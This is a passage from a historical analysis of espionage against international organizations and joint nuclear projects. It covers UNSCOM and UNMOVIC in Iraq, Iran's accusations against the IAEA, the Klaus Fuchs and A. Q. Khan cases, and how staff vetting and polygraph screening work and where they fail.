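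Annan's staff seem to have helped make the affair public. The Post initially reported that Annan had "convincing evidence" that UNSCOM had helped American spying. His spokesman then said he had "no evidence of any kind", and Annan telephoned the US secretary of state to support Butler. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, report that the State Department blamed the leaks on people on Annan's floor of the UN building. Their sources said that Annan and his advisers wanted Butler to go because they thought Russia and China would never see sanctions lifted while he was in charge. The leak may well have been politically motivated, but American officials confirmed much of its content within two days.

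By then the inspectors had left Iraq. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Iraq stopped inspections on 5 August 1998 and the monitoring of known sites on 31 October. UNSCOM withdrew its people just before the December bombing. Afterwards Iraq refused to discuss their return unless the Council first lifted sanctions.

The Security Council could not agree on a response. Russia, France and China wanted to end sanctions and rely on monitoring to keep Iraq from rearming, while the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament first. This split went back to about 1992, when Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry and the Council did nothing while crowds attacked the inspectors' cars. In 1997, US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright indicated that sanctions would stay even if Iraq disarmed, which gave Iraq much less reason to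 cooperate.

Accounts differ on what ended UNSCOM. Ritter told Weiner that "the U.S. killed UNSCOM". Kay thought Iraq's obstruction was the real problem, but that Ritter's disclosures had led to the commission's effective end. Vest and Madsen thought the spying revelations had ended it.

The inspectors had left before the revelations, and the bombing and the split in the Council would probably have kept UNSCOM out of Iraq for a long time anyway. But the affair made it much harder to send the same organization back. It gave Russia a better argument for abolishing UNSCOM, and gave Iraq evidence for an accusation it had been making for years. Butler, who was already under attack in the Council, announced in February that he would not seek another term.

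### UNMOVIC: UN staff and a one-way flow of intelligence

A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported to the Council on 27 March 1999. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the Atomic Energy Agency, and they wanted inspections to be "if anything, more intrusive". But they also recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were international civil servants, bound by Article 100 of the Charter and paid by the UN. Its chairman, Hans Blix, a Swede who had earlier led the International Atomic Energy Agency, welcomed intelligence from governments but gave them none in return. This ended the practice under UNSCOM, when governments that helped the inspectors had often received information in return,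 such as the American photographs that Israel saw or the radio traffic that went to Fort Meade.

This had drawbacks. A national weapons laboratory could no longer send UNMOVIC its best missile engineer for a few weeks at its own expense. UNMOVIC had to hire and train its own staff, and some of the people who knew Iraq's programmes best were government employees. It also had no eavesdropping operation, so it depended on what governments chose to tell it, and they had less to gain by sharing information. In 2004 the CIA acknowledged that it had not told UNMOVIC about 21 of the 105 sites the agency had considered most suspicious. The one-way rule may not have been the reason, since intelligence agencies also withhold information to protect their sources.

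The new rules did not get inspectors into Iraq any sooner. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) reported no inspections since 1998. It also cited a CIA report that Iraq's weapons were difficult to assess without people on the ground, and that Iraq might be hiding up to 6,000 chemical weapons. The United States had helped to discredit the inspectors who could have corrected its estimates. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a long search, which Duelfer directed in its final stage, found no such stockpile.

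UNMOVIC began inspections in November 2002 and left in March 2003, just before the invasion. It inspected for less than four months, which was too short to show how well its staffing rules worked. A UN contract stopped a home government from paying an inspector, but the government could still offer him his next job or ask what he remembered.

### Iran's accusations against the Atomic Energy Agency

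Iran has made similar accusations against the International Atomic Energy Agency and its Argentine head, Rafael Grossi. *Iran claims without evidence that it took Israeli nuclear files* (Gambrell, 2025) reported that Iran's intelligence minister announced in June 2025 that his service had seized a large collection of secret Israeli files, but offered no evidence. On 10 June an Iranian news agency, citing an intelligence source, said the files proved that the Agency had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel. According to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, the source also alleged that the Agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

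The documents Iran then published did not support this. They did not appear to deal directly with Grossi's work at the Agency, according to an Israeli report, Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, described what looked like a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the Agency asked Grossi for a meeting. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, and ambassadors there routinely ask one another for meetings. Other documents were emails about panel discussions.

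Later that year Iran released more material, including personal photographs of Grossi and his family. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports the intelligence minister's explanation that Israel had been spying on the Agency. If the photographs are genuine, they fit that explanation better than the original charge that Grossi was following Israel's orders, because Israel would have less need to spy on him if he were.

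Other claims had even less support, such as an Iranian lawmaker's allegation that guards kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes, reported in Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025). Grossi, in turn, said the Agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and studied confidential Agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*.

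Iran repeated the accusations in November 2026, after a war with the United States and Israel that began in February. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organization, told a Russian broadcaster that Grossi was passing information to Iran's enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) mentions no evidence and no immediate reply from the Agency. Ten days later, a foreign ministry spokesman complained that Western media kept getting the Agency's reports before their official release, according to Sputnik's *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026). This complaint is easier to believe, but the Agency circulates such reports to its member states, so a leak could come from any of their missions.

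Iran's motive for making these charges is not enough reason to dismiss them, since Iraq had a motive too and was partly right. But American officials confirmed much of what had happened with UNSCOM in 1999, and no one in a comparable position has confirmed the charges about the Agency. A government may have recruited an inspector or broken into the Agency's computers without Grossi's knowledge, but what Iran has published does not show this.

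The accusations have nevertheless helped Iran justify keeping inspectors out. It expelled them in July 2025, after Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites, according to Stimson Center's *Iran begins nuclear standoff by suspending cooperation with IAEA*. In September 2026 Grossi said inspectors had had virtually no access for six months, as Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reported. Two months later he said the Agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, and that Iran was making the inspectors' return depend on a wider agreement, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026).

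## Klaus Fuchs and A. Q. Khan: spies in joint nuclear projects

Some governments that lent people to UNSCOM used them to gather intelligence for themselves. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, whom Britain lent to the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, instead betrayed both countries by spying for the Soviet Union, which had no part in the project.

Fuchs came from Germany, where his father was a Lutheran pastor who later became a Quaker. As a student at Kiel, he left the Social Democrats for the Communist Party. He went into hiding in 1933, when the Nazis began to hunt Communists, and the party told him to finish his studies abroad. He reached Britain by way of France and took doctorates at Bristol and Edinburgh. The fullest early account of his case is *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, though its version of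 his youth comes mostly from journalists.

### How Britain came to clear a Communist

Britain interned Fuchs in 1940 along with most other Germans in the country, and shipped him to a camp in Canada. Distinguished scientists protested that his skills were going to waste. Rudolf Peierls, himself a refugee from Germany, wanted Fuchs to join him at Birmingham University, where he was working on the theory of an atomic weapon. Most good theoreticians already had other war work. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls's recollection that there was "at first some difficulty about security clearance". Officials told Peierls he could not tell Fuchs what the work was about. Peierls objected that Fuchs could not do this kind of theory without knowing the whole problem, and he got his way.

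By 1941 the British government knew of one serious piece of evidence against Fuchs. Reports from the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, named him as a Communist. The government could not check the reports, and the Gestapo was not an impartial source on a refugee. MI5, the British security service, asked the Birmingham police whether Fuchs's politics had attracted attention. The chief constable replied that they had not, and added that Peierls, who wanted to hire Fuchs, vouched for him.

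At Fuchs's trial, the Attorney General said wartime investigators had found him immersed in his research and had found no links between him and British Communists. That was probably a fair summary, but the investigators had looked for political activity, and Fuchs had shown little of it in Britain.

The decision to clear Fuchs was easier to defend at the time than it looks now. Britain was mainly trying to keep the work from Germany, and a Communist refugee was very unlikely to help Hitler. The writer Rebecca West, whom the Joint Committee quotes, said an earlier tribunal had even accepted his party membership as proof that he was anti-Nazi. The Soviet Union was also an ally from June 1941.

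Fuchs received his clearance in 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by British government historians, and became a British citizen the following year. When he learned what the work was for, he volunteered to inform the Soviet Union and made contact through another Communist. A Soviet document cited by Spartacus Educational dates this contact to August 1941, but The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*, a summary of his MI5 file, dates his offer to 1942.

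He then met Soviet agents every two or three months until he left Britain in December 1943. At first he handed over only his own papers. They dealt with gaseous diffusion, a way of separating the type of uranium needed for a bomb by pumping uranium gas through fine barriers. Soon he was passing on everything he had.

### What Fuchs saw in New York and Los Alamos

Britain, the United States and Canada had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work together on atomic energy. Fuchs went to New York that December with the British Mission, the group of scientists Britain sent to help. The Americans were designing a huge diffusion plant for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and he worked on controlling the flow of gas through it.

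Two Americans who had worked with Fuchs wrote to the Joint Committee about what he had learned. Karl Cohen, who had directed theoretical work on the plant at Columbia University, wrote that Fuchs gained complete knowledge of its process design. Fuchs understood the theory so well that he could have worked out the whole programme from scattered pieces of information. He probably also arrived with an unusually broad view of the bomb project, because British theorists had worked on every part of it, while the Americans kept the parts separate.

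The second letter came from the former head of process development at Kellex, the company that designed the plant. He thought the British calculations were helpful, but that none was vital to the plant's success. To get this help, the Americans had given Fuchs the design of one of their most important plants, because the calculations required the number and size of its stages, their temperatures and pressures, and the planned output of uranium.

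In August 1944 Fuchs moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, and stayed until June 1946. The Americans needed the British much more there. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that several members of the British Mission led research groups. Fuchs worked in the theoretical division under Hans Bethe, who called him one of its most valuable men and said he "knew everything we did". Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wrote that the Mission had "complete access to all information and all reports", even in areas where it did no work.

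Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed written data on the design of the first atomic bombs. He also knew about plans for better ones and early ideas for the hydrogen bomb. The New York Times science writer William Laurence said Fuchs had confessed to passing on hydrogen bomb secrets too. An American courier, Harry Gold, collected the papers at meetings in New York, Boston and Santa Fe.

After the war Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main atomic research laboratory, and passed on information about British work. By his own account, he had growing doubts about Soviet policy and was no longer sure he should hand over everything. He missed one meeting because he was ill, then decided not to go to the next.

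Fuchs's behaviour at work gave little sign that he was a spy. He obeyed the security rules carefully and was neither keen nor reluctant when colleagues talked about sharing science with other countries. "If he was a spy, he played his role absolutely perfectly," Bethe said after the arrest.

### Why General Groves took Britain's word

General Leslie Groves, the American officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, the bomb programme, never had Fuchs investigated. According to a summary the FBI wrote in 1950, the British Supply Mission in North America assured him that British security had cleared every member of the British Mission before they travelled. The FBI had agreed in April 1943 to leave the project's staff to the Army. It received Fuchs's name in March 1944, but only because it had asked who the British scientists were.

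The Quebec Agreement did not say how the partners would clear their people. According to the Joint Committee, the project's security officers did not ask for the evidence behind the British assurance because the United Kingdom was "a sovereign nation". The chief constable had said he knew nothing against Fuchs, and MI5 had let him work on the bomb despite the Gestapo reports. Groves received only a general statement that everyone had been cleared, with no sign that anyone had hesitated over Fuchs.

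Groves had reasons to accept it. He was in a hurry, and almost all American scientists believed they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. American investigators also could not have questioned people in Kiel during the war, and they might well have cleared Fuchs too.

But they could at least have weighed the Gestapo reports for themselves. Britain could not easily judge the reports impartially, because it was short of theoretical physicists and its standing in the partnership depended partly on the scientists it could offer. A government in that position can give a questionable candidate the benefit of the doubt without meaning to deceive anyone, and a partner that cannot see the evidence cannot tell whether this has happened.

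Besides Fuchs, Britain mistakenly vouched for Alan Nunn May, a physicist who gave a Soviet officer samples of uranium in Canada in 1945, and Bruno Pontecorvo, who fled to the Soviet bloc in 1950. The Joint Committee had no proof that Pontecorvo had spied before he fled.

The Americans cleared Fuchs a second time, when they could no longer plead wartime urgency. Since 1946, US law had provided for the FBI to investigate people with access to secret atomic data. In October 1947 a British official in Washington asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had taken over from Groves, to clear Fuchs for a visit. The Commission cleared him by letter two weeks later without consulting the FBI, and Fuchs came to discuss which wartime secrets the three countries could safely publish.

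After Fuchs's arrest, the Commission said its policy was to accept British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours". In March 1950 the FBI proposed that a partner government also send a report on the person it had cleared. An honest report on Fuchs would have mentioned the Gestapo's allegation.

### Confession in 1950

American codebreakers exposed Fuchs through Venona, a programme to decrypt Soviet telegrams from the war. In the telegrams they found a source with the cover name "Rest". The FBI and British intelligence identified him as Fuchs in August 1949, according to a memorandum by the codebreaking agency AFSA (1950). The decisive clue was a scientific paper that Rest had given to the Soviets in June 1944. The FBI obtained a copy and found that the author was K. Fuchs.

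The FBI then found that it already had other information about Fuchs. His name was in a notebook from the Canadian spy case and in a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents. His sister in Massachusetts had married a man who had belonged to the Communist Party. Nobody had asked the FBI to look for this information. If someone had asked in 1947, what the FBI found might have been enough to prevent the second clearance.

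Fuchs at first denied the accusation, then confessed to MI5. The police arrested him in early February 1950, and on 1 March a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. The prosecution read out part of his confession, in which he said he had felt "complete confidence in Russian policy" and had kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind. He had accepted only small sums of money.

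The Americans still needed British permission to question Fuchs about what had happened in their own laboratory. British officials said it would be unprecedented to let a foreign police force question a British prisoner, and the FBI could not see him until 20 May. The FBI complained that the delay had held up its search for his American contact. Fuchs identified Gold as the contact from photographs, and information from Gold led to David Greenglass, another spy at Los Alamos.

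### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Groves thought Fuchs alone might have brought the test forward by a year, and Oppenheimer thought by as much as a year. The Joint Committee's staff put the combined effect of Fuchs, May, Greenglass and Pontecorvo at 18 months or more. Laurence estimated at least three years and possibly ten.

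None of them had access to Soviet records. The committee's staff judged that the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. For example, the United States had built three kinds of plant for separating uranium, and only gaseous diffusion proved worth keeping, so a country that knew this in advance could skip the other two.

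This reasoning works better for scientific dead ends than for mines and reactors, which take time to build even from perfect plans. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Fuchs's excellent information about separating uranium cannot have hastened it much. The 18-month estimate also includes a contribution from Pontecorvo, who may not have spied at all, and omits any from Theodore Hall, who was a spy.

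Historians still disagree about how much spying sped up the Soviet bomb. Some stress that the first bomb closely followed the American design. Others emphasize that uranium was scarce and that Soviet scientists had to check stolen figures for themselves. Cook writes in *Radioactive Leak* that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected early reports of the Western project were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. An estimate that spying saved one or two years seems reasonable, but it rests on guesses about how the Soviet programme would have gone without spies.

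### Two Americans at Los Alamos

Greenglass and Hall were both Americans, and no foreign government had lent them to the project, so secondment does not explain their spying.

Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League in New York at 16, but the Army still sent him to Los Alamos as a machinist in 1944. He worked on moulds for the explosive charges that squeezed the bomb's core, and did not know what they were for until his wife told him. She had learned it from members of a Soviet spy ring who wanted to recruit him. He supplied sketches, a description of the bomb and the names of colleagues who might be willing to help.

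His information was worth much less than Fuchs's. When a Soviet official asked him for a formula for the explosive charges, he lacked the scientific training to provide it. Gold later offered to visit him again on a trip to see Fuchs, but Gold's Soviet superior did not think it worthwhile.

Hall was a young physicist from New York who came to Los Alamos straight from Harvard. While on leave in late 1944, he offered to help the Soviet Union, and he gave it information about the plutonium bomb. He later said he had feared what would happen if only the United States had such a weapon. The FBI identified him from the decoded telegrams and questioned him in 1951, but he did not confess and the government never prosecuted him.

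Fuchs, Greenglass and Hall all sympathized with communism or the Soviet Union before they had access to secrets, so secondment did not create Fuchs's sympathy. Nor was he spying to please Britain, which had lent him to the project. His secondment took him to Los Alamos and discouraged the Americans from checking him. It is uncertain how much a check would have achieved. The Army was free to investigate Greenglass, whose Communist past was easier to look into because it was in New York and not in wartime Germany, and it still let him work at Los Alamos.

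### Khan's job with a Dutch subcontractor

Thirty years later, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained secrets from a joint European project, though he was not on loan to it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to develop the gas centrifuge together. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains their treaty, signed at Almelo in the Netherlands in 1970. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at great speed, which separates the lighter type from the heavier. Power stations need uranium that has been enriched somewhat, and bombs need uranium that has been enriched much more. A company called Urenco ran the joint business.

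Khan had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Louvain. In 1972 he took a job at FDO, an engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. The three governments had foreseen the risk of hiring someone like him. Nobody had asked their joint committee about Khan, although people from a fourth country could see confidential information only if the committee agreed, as the junior energy minister Norman Lamont explained to the British Parliament (Hansard 1979).

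The rule was sensible, but each government applied it on its own territory, so a Dutch subcontractor could give a Pakistani engineer access to British and German secrets without London or Bonn knowing he existed.

Khan also spent a short time at the Almelo plant as a translator. According to Slijper's *Project Butter Factory* (2007), a report for a Dutch research institute, Khan translated documents on the G-2, an advanced German centrifuge, and did metallurgical research for another model, the 4-M. The Dutch radio programme Argos (2004) obtained a secret 1979 government report that concluded Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge held at FDO. This probably included knowledge of the 4-M, then the most modern type.

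In 1974, the year India tested its first nuclear device, Khan is said to have written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services. If so, he volunteered, as Fuchs had.

### The warnings from Frits Veerman

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious of Khan. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a review of how the authorities had treated him, describes his warnings. Veerman said Khan asked him in 1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice telephoned the office of a director at FDO's parent company to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague. He did not give his own name, and the ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's.

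In 1976 he told his supervisor he was surprised that a foreigner could see equipment for which he himself had undergone a security check. He spoke in general terms because he knew the supervisor and Khan were on good terms. He made a detailed report to the company only in September 1976, with an officer of the Dutch security service present, about nine months after Khan had left for Pakistan.

Others had also become suspicious. Khan had behaved oddly at a nuclear trade fair in Basel in October 1975, and FDO moved him to a different position. He then went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back. The transfer may have limited what else he could learn, but he had already worked at the firm for three years.

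In 1977 Khan wrote to Veerman asking for photographs of secret material. Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. According to a later security service report, he said someone at the company had told him it would be better to burn the letter than to let the police see it. Veerman kept the letter. FDO applied for permission to dismiss him that October, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in 1978. The Dutch ombudsman found in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with the information he had given to the security service. Much later, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that the dismissal probably was connected with his reports, and recognized him as a whistleblower.

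Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch minister of economic affairs in 1975 and later prime minister, gave a different explanation for why Khan got away. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request* reports him as saying that the CIA asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more. According to Slijper, Lubbers said the Americans twice told the Dutch not to arrest Khan. Lubbers was in a position to know, but he said this decades later, when it helped to excuse the Dutch government. Even if he was right, his account does not explain why Khan had access.

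The Dutch did not warn their partners either. Britain asked for a full report only in April 1979, after press reports, and received one in October. Lamont said Britain still had no satisfactory explanation for the silence. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had raised the matter, argued that an earlier warning might have made British officials ask why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which can power centrifuges. Britain put export controls on the inverters only in November 1978. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in January 1980 that the Dutch inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials understood the importance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

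### The case against Khan

The Dutch government published a shortened version of its report in 1980. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the investigators could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power, though they thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained it through him. The original stayed secret until December 2005.

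In November 1983 an Amsterdam court tried Khan in his absence, convicted him of espionage and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that prosecutors did not pursue the case again because they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or obtain the documents he had taken there. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, they also thought too much time had passed. FDO, which had been investigated for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request, was acquitted in 1984.

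The court's file on Khan later disappeared. Dawn reported that one of the judges who had convicted him suspected the CIA was involved. In 2005, the Dutch archives inspectorate thought that officials had probably destroyed the file under the normal rules, but could not rule out that someone had borrowed it and never returned it.

Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, which the country's president named after him in 1981. After the Dutch case against him collapsed, the Netherlands declared him unwelcome and, in 1988, detained and expelled him, but it also let him visit at least three times on humanitarian grounds. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2004 Khan confessed to supplying nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Pakistan pardoned him.

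## Vetting: who investigates the staff and who decides

Vetting means investigating a person's background, ties and conduct before and during their access to secrets. It is meant to prevent mistakes like those made with Fuchs, whom Groves accepted on Britain's word, and Khan, who saw centrifuge secrets although nobody had asked the three partner governments about him. An international organization can vet its staff itself or leave the vetting to each person's home state or to the host state.

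| Arrangement | Who investigates and holds the file | Who decides | Where a person can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organization checks alone | Its personnel or security office | The head of the organization | An international tribunal for existing staff, usually nowhere for outside candidates |
| The home state clears its own nationals | The home state's security authority | The home state | The home state's courts or appeal body, if its law provides one |
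| The host state checks everyone | The host state's security service | The host state, or the organization on its advice | The host state's courts, if its law allows |

Most UN bodies check their own staff. A personnel office can confirm a degree, telephone former employers and ask about criminal convictions. It cannot open police or intelligence files, so it depends on governments for much of what a candidate has hidden. These limits helped the KGB place officers with invented careers. Checking its own staff does leave the organization free to choose, because no government can block a candidate by refusing a clearance.

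NATO and the EU rely on home-state clearance, a security clearance that a person's own government issues and the other members accept. Under NATO's *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020), each member's security authority investigates its own nationals and decides whether to grant, refuse or revoke a clearance. For material classified Confidential or Secret, it checks the person's identity, citizenship, and police and security records over at least the past five years. For Top Secret material, it goes back ten years, or seven if it conducts interviews, and also checks finances, education, jobs and military service.

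The employing body sees almost none of the home state's investigation. The standard form gives the person's name and birth details, the level of clearance and an expiry date, with a space for remarks. In the EU, the institution also decides for itself whether to allow access, but it still relies on the home state's investigation.

Host states rarely check everyone, partly because they know little about people who have just arrived. The UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) says Britain will consider vetting non-British nationals only if they work for a UK contractor and have lived in the country for the past five years. An organization that applied such a rule to all its staff could recruit almost no one from abroad.

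A host state that vetted all staff could, however, catch a foreigner who spies for their home state, since it has no reason to protect that person. But it would also acquire a file on the debts, affairs and relatives of every foreign official, which its intelligence service could use to recruit some of them. Its own nationals would be the only staff vetted by their home state. NATO gives the host a small role in renewing clearances. The home state asks the host to search its records, then makes the decision itself.

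### Why a home state may clear its own spy

A home state is well placed to find nationals who spy for outsiders. It holds their police and military records, and its investigators can question their old neighbours in the local language. It also has reason to vet carefully, because NATO's files contain its own secrets as well as its allies'. Under the NATO directive, investigators look for links to hostile intelligence services, serious debt, unexplained wealth, and relatives whom a foreign service could put under pressure. A Norwegian official paid by Russia to spy might well fail on one of these points.

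Suppose instead that a physicist at NATO has agreed to copy documents for her own ministry. Her contacts with her country's intelligence service are not foreign contacts, and the directive makes an exception for associations authorized as part of official duty. The security authority has good reason to confirm her clearance if it knows what she is doing. Otherwise, it is unlikely to find out by checking for debts to foreigners.

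If NATO later became suspicious of her, the directive says it must report its concern to the authority that issued her clearance, and that authority decides whether she keeps it. NATO would then be asking her government to judge whether she was spying for her government. NATO's one remedy of its own would be for her managers to decide that she no longer needed certain files, since access requires a need to know as well as a clearance.

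Home-state clearance is therefore much more useful to an alliance that mainly fears an outside power than to an organization whose own member states want its secrets. It can also fail against an outside power, as it did with Fuchs.

The arrangement also gives governments leverage over honest officials. When a home state suspends or revokes a clearance, the employing body must deny that person access to classified material, and the directive does not require the state to tell the employer why. A ministry is not allowed to order an official to change a report, but it could make it impossible for her to do her job by withdrawing her clearance, and she would have to contest that decision in her own country.

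### The American loyalty programme at the UN

The United States vetted its own citizens at the UN for more than thirty years. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury in New York questioned American members of the Secretariat about communism and spying. Some refused to answer, invoking their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. Trygve Lie, the UN's first Secretary-General, ended the contracts of several temporary staff and asked three jurists what he could do about the permanent ones.

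The jurists advised Lie that a refusal to answer was enough reason to dismiss even permanent staff. He did so in December, and more Americans lost their jobs in 1953. He was in a weak position, because the United States was the UN's host and largest contributor, and Congress was angry. But he had dismissed people for refusing to answer their own government's questions, without evidence that they had done their UN work badly.

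President Truman signed Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953. Its preamble, reproduced in the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422*, relies on the advice the jurists gave Secretary-General Lie. Lie let the FBI into the UN building to fingerprint and question American staff. Hammarskjöld, who succeeded him that April, made the FBI leave in November.

Under the order, the Secretary-General sent the US government the name of every American the UN employed or was considering hiring. Officials searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies, and if they found anything "derogatory", the FBI began a full investigation. A loyalty board then advised whether there was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty to the US government. The State Department passed this opinion to the Secretary-General, who was formally free to ignore it. In the 1950s the programme covered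 about 3,000 Americans at the UN and other organizations that had agreed to take part.

In August 1953 the UN Administrative Tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed staff. It held that invoking a constitutional right was not serious misconduct, so Lie had no grounds to dismiss permanent staff for it. Hammarskjöld declined to take back the four whose reinstatement the Tribunal had ordered, so the Tribunal awarded them money instead. The awards came to about $180,000. The United States opposed paying them, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly could refuse to pay.

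On 13 July 1954 the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation the UN Administrative Tribunal had awarded to dismissed staff. The Assembly had set up the Tribunal as a real court, so its judgments bound the whole UN, including the Assembly. The Assembly paid, but in 1955 it created the review procedure that Yakimetz later used. The opinion protected dismissed staff members' compensation but did not get their jobs back. It also did nothing for Americans whom the UN had never hired.

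Loyalty investigations probably kept many more people out of UN jobs than they removed. According to testimony to Congress quoted in *Hinton v. Devine* (E.D. Pa. 1986), the UN had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds by 1963, but "in many instances" it had decided not to select someone for that reason. The UN did not put Americans on its payroll until their investigations were complete. The US government thus had much of the influence over appointments that states had refused to give one another in 1945.

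David Ozonoff, a doctor and expert on health planning, was the first to defeat the order in an appeals court. He had gone through a full FBI investigation in 1970 to get six months' work at the World Health Organization, and did not want to repeat it. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the order violated his freedom of speech. The order counted "advocacy of revolution" and even advocacy of sedition against an applicant, so a cautious person would avoid lawful political opinions. The court limited its ruling to applicants to the World Health Organization, and noted that the organization apparently had no similar agreement with any other state.

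William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books on China, brought the wider challenge. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had hired him three years running to advise on grasslands in Inner Mongolia, and each time he received a clearance after a check on his loyalty to the United States. In 1983 he received no clearance, so he did not get the job. He returned to the same project that year as an employee of the Chinese government.

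Hinton's clearance arrived about twenty months late, in April 1984, after he had sued. On 8 April 1986 the district court struck down the whole order. It found that the order never defined "loyalty" or "derogatory information", and allowed officials to send damaging material to an employer before the person had a chance to answer it. The order also applied to every American in every post, however harmless the work. According to Roy's *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, the court barred the government from advising international organizations about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen".

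The government's lawyers argued that American staff were "de facto" representatives of the United States. They said the programme kept an organization from wrongly assuming that someone like Hinton would represent American interests on a team that balanced the interests of several members. But under Article 100 of the Charter, UN staff are not supposed to represent their governments.

The programme brought little visible gain in security. The cases of Greenglass and Hall show that the fear behind it had some basis, and the checks may have kept some real agents away. But the programme did not cover the Soviet officers in the Secretariat, and it tested loyalty to Washington, not to the UN. An American willing to copy UN files for the CIA would have passed easily. The harm to independence is easier to see, because thousands of officials knew that one government kept a file on their politics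 and could send it to their employer.

### Ten spies among 10,000 people

Even an investigator with no national bias would face a statistical problem. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) analyzes this problem for the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The report reviews the evidence on polygraph screening, including the tests at the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories.

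*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* gives an example of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The examiners set the test to catch 80 per cent of spies, so 8 of the 10 fail. About 16 per cent of the innocent employees, or 1,598 out of 9,990, also fail, because nervousness and other causes can produce the same responses as lying. Of the 1,606 people who fail, only 8 are spies, or about one in 200. The other two spies pass, along with 8,392 innocent colleagues.

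If the examiners make the test more lenient, only 39 innocent people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. Of the 41 people who fail, two are spies, or about one in 20.

These results depend mainly on how rare spies are. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were guilty, as might be true of suspects in criminal cases, the test at its stricter setting would catch 4,000 of them and fail about 800 innocent people. Five out of six people who failed would then be guilty, even though the test would be no more accurate than before.

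The National Research Council considered even this too optimistic. The example assumes a score of 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, and real screening is very unlikely to do so well. A spy may also have learned to beat the test. The council advised that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Congress told the Department of Energy to revise its polygraph programme in light of the findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

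The calculation applies to any screening method of similar accuracy, including an interview or a program that flags unusual downloads. Investigators could try to reduce the share of innocent people among those who fail by testing only a group with many spies in it. If a quarter of the 469 Soviet nationals at the UN itself were intelligence officers, as the American estimate held, about 94 officers and 56 other people would have failed the same test. But that estimate was uncertain, and people may do worse on the test because their group is under suspicion. The council found evidence that truthful people can show the responses examiners expect from liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty.

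### When people start spying

Studies of known spies can suggest what else to look for, but they omit spies who were never caught. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for a US defence research centre, used press reports, court records and other public sources to examine 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offences. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later.

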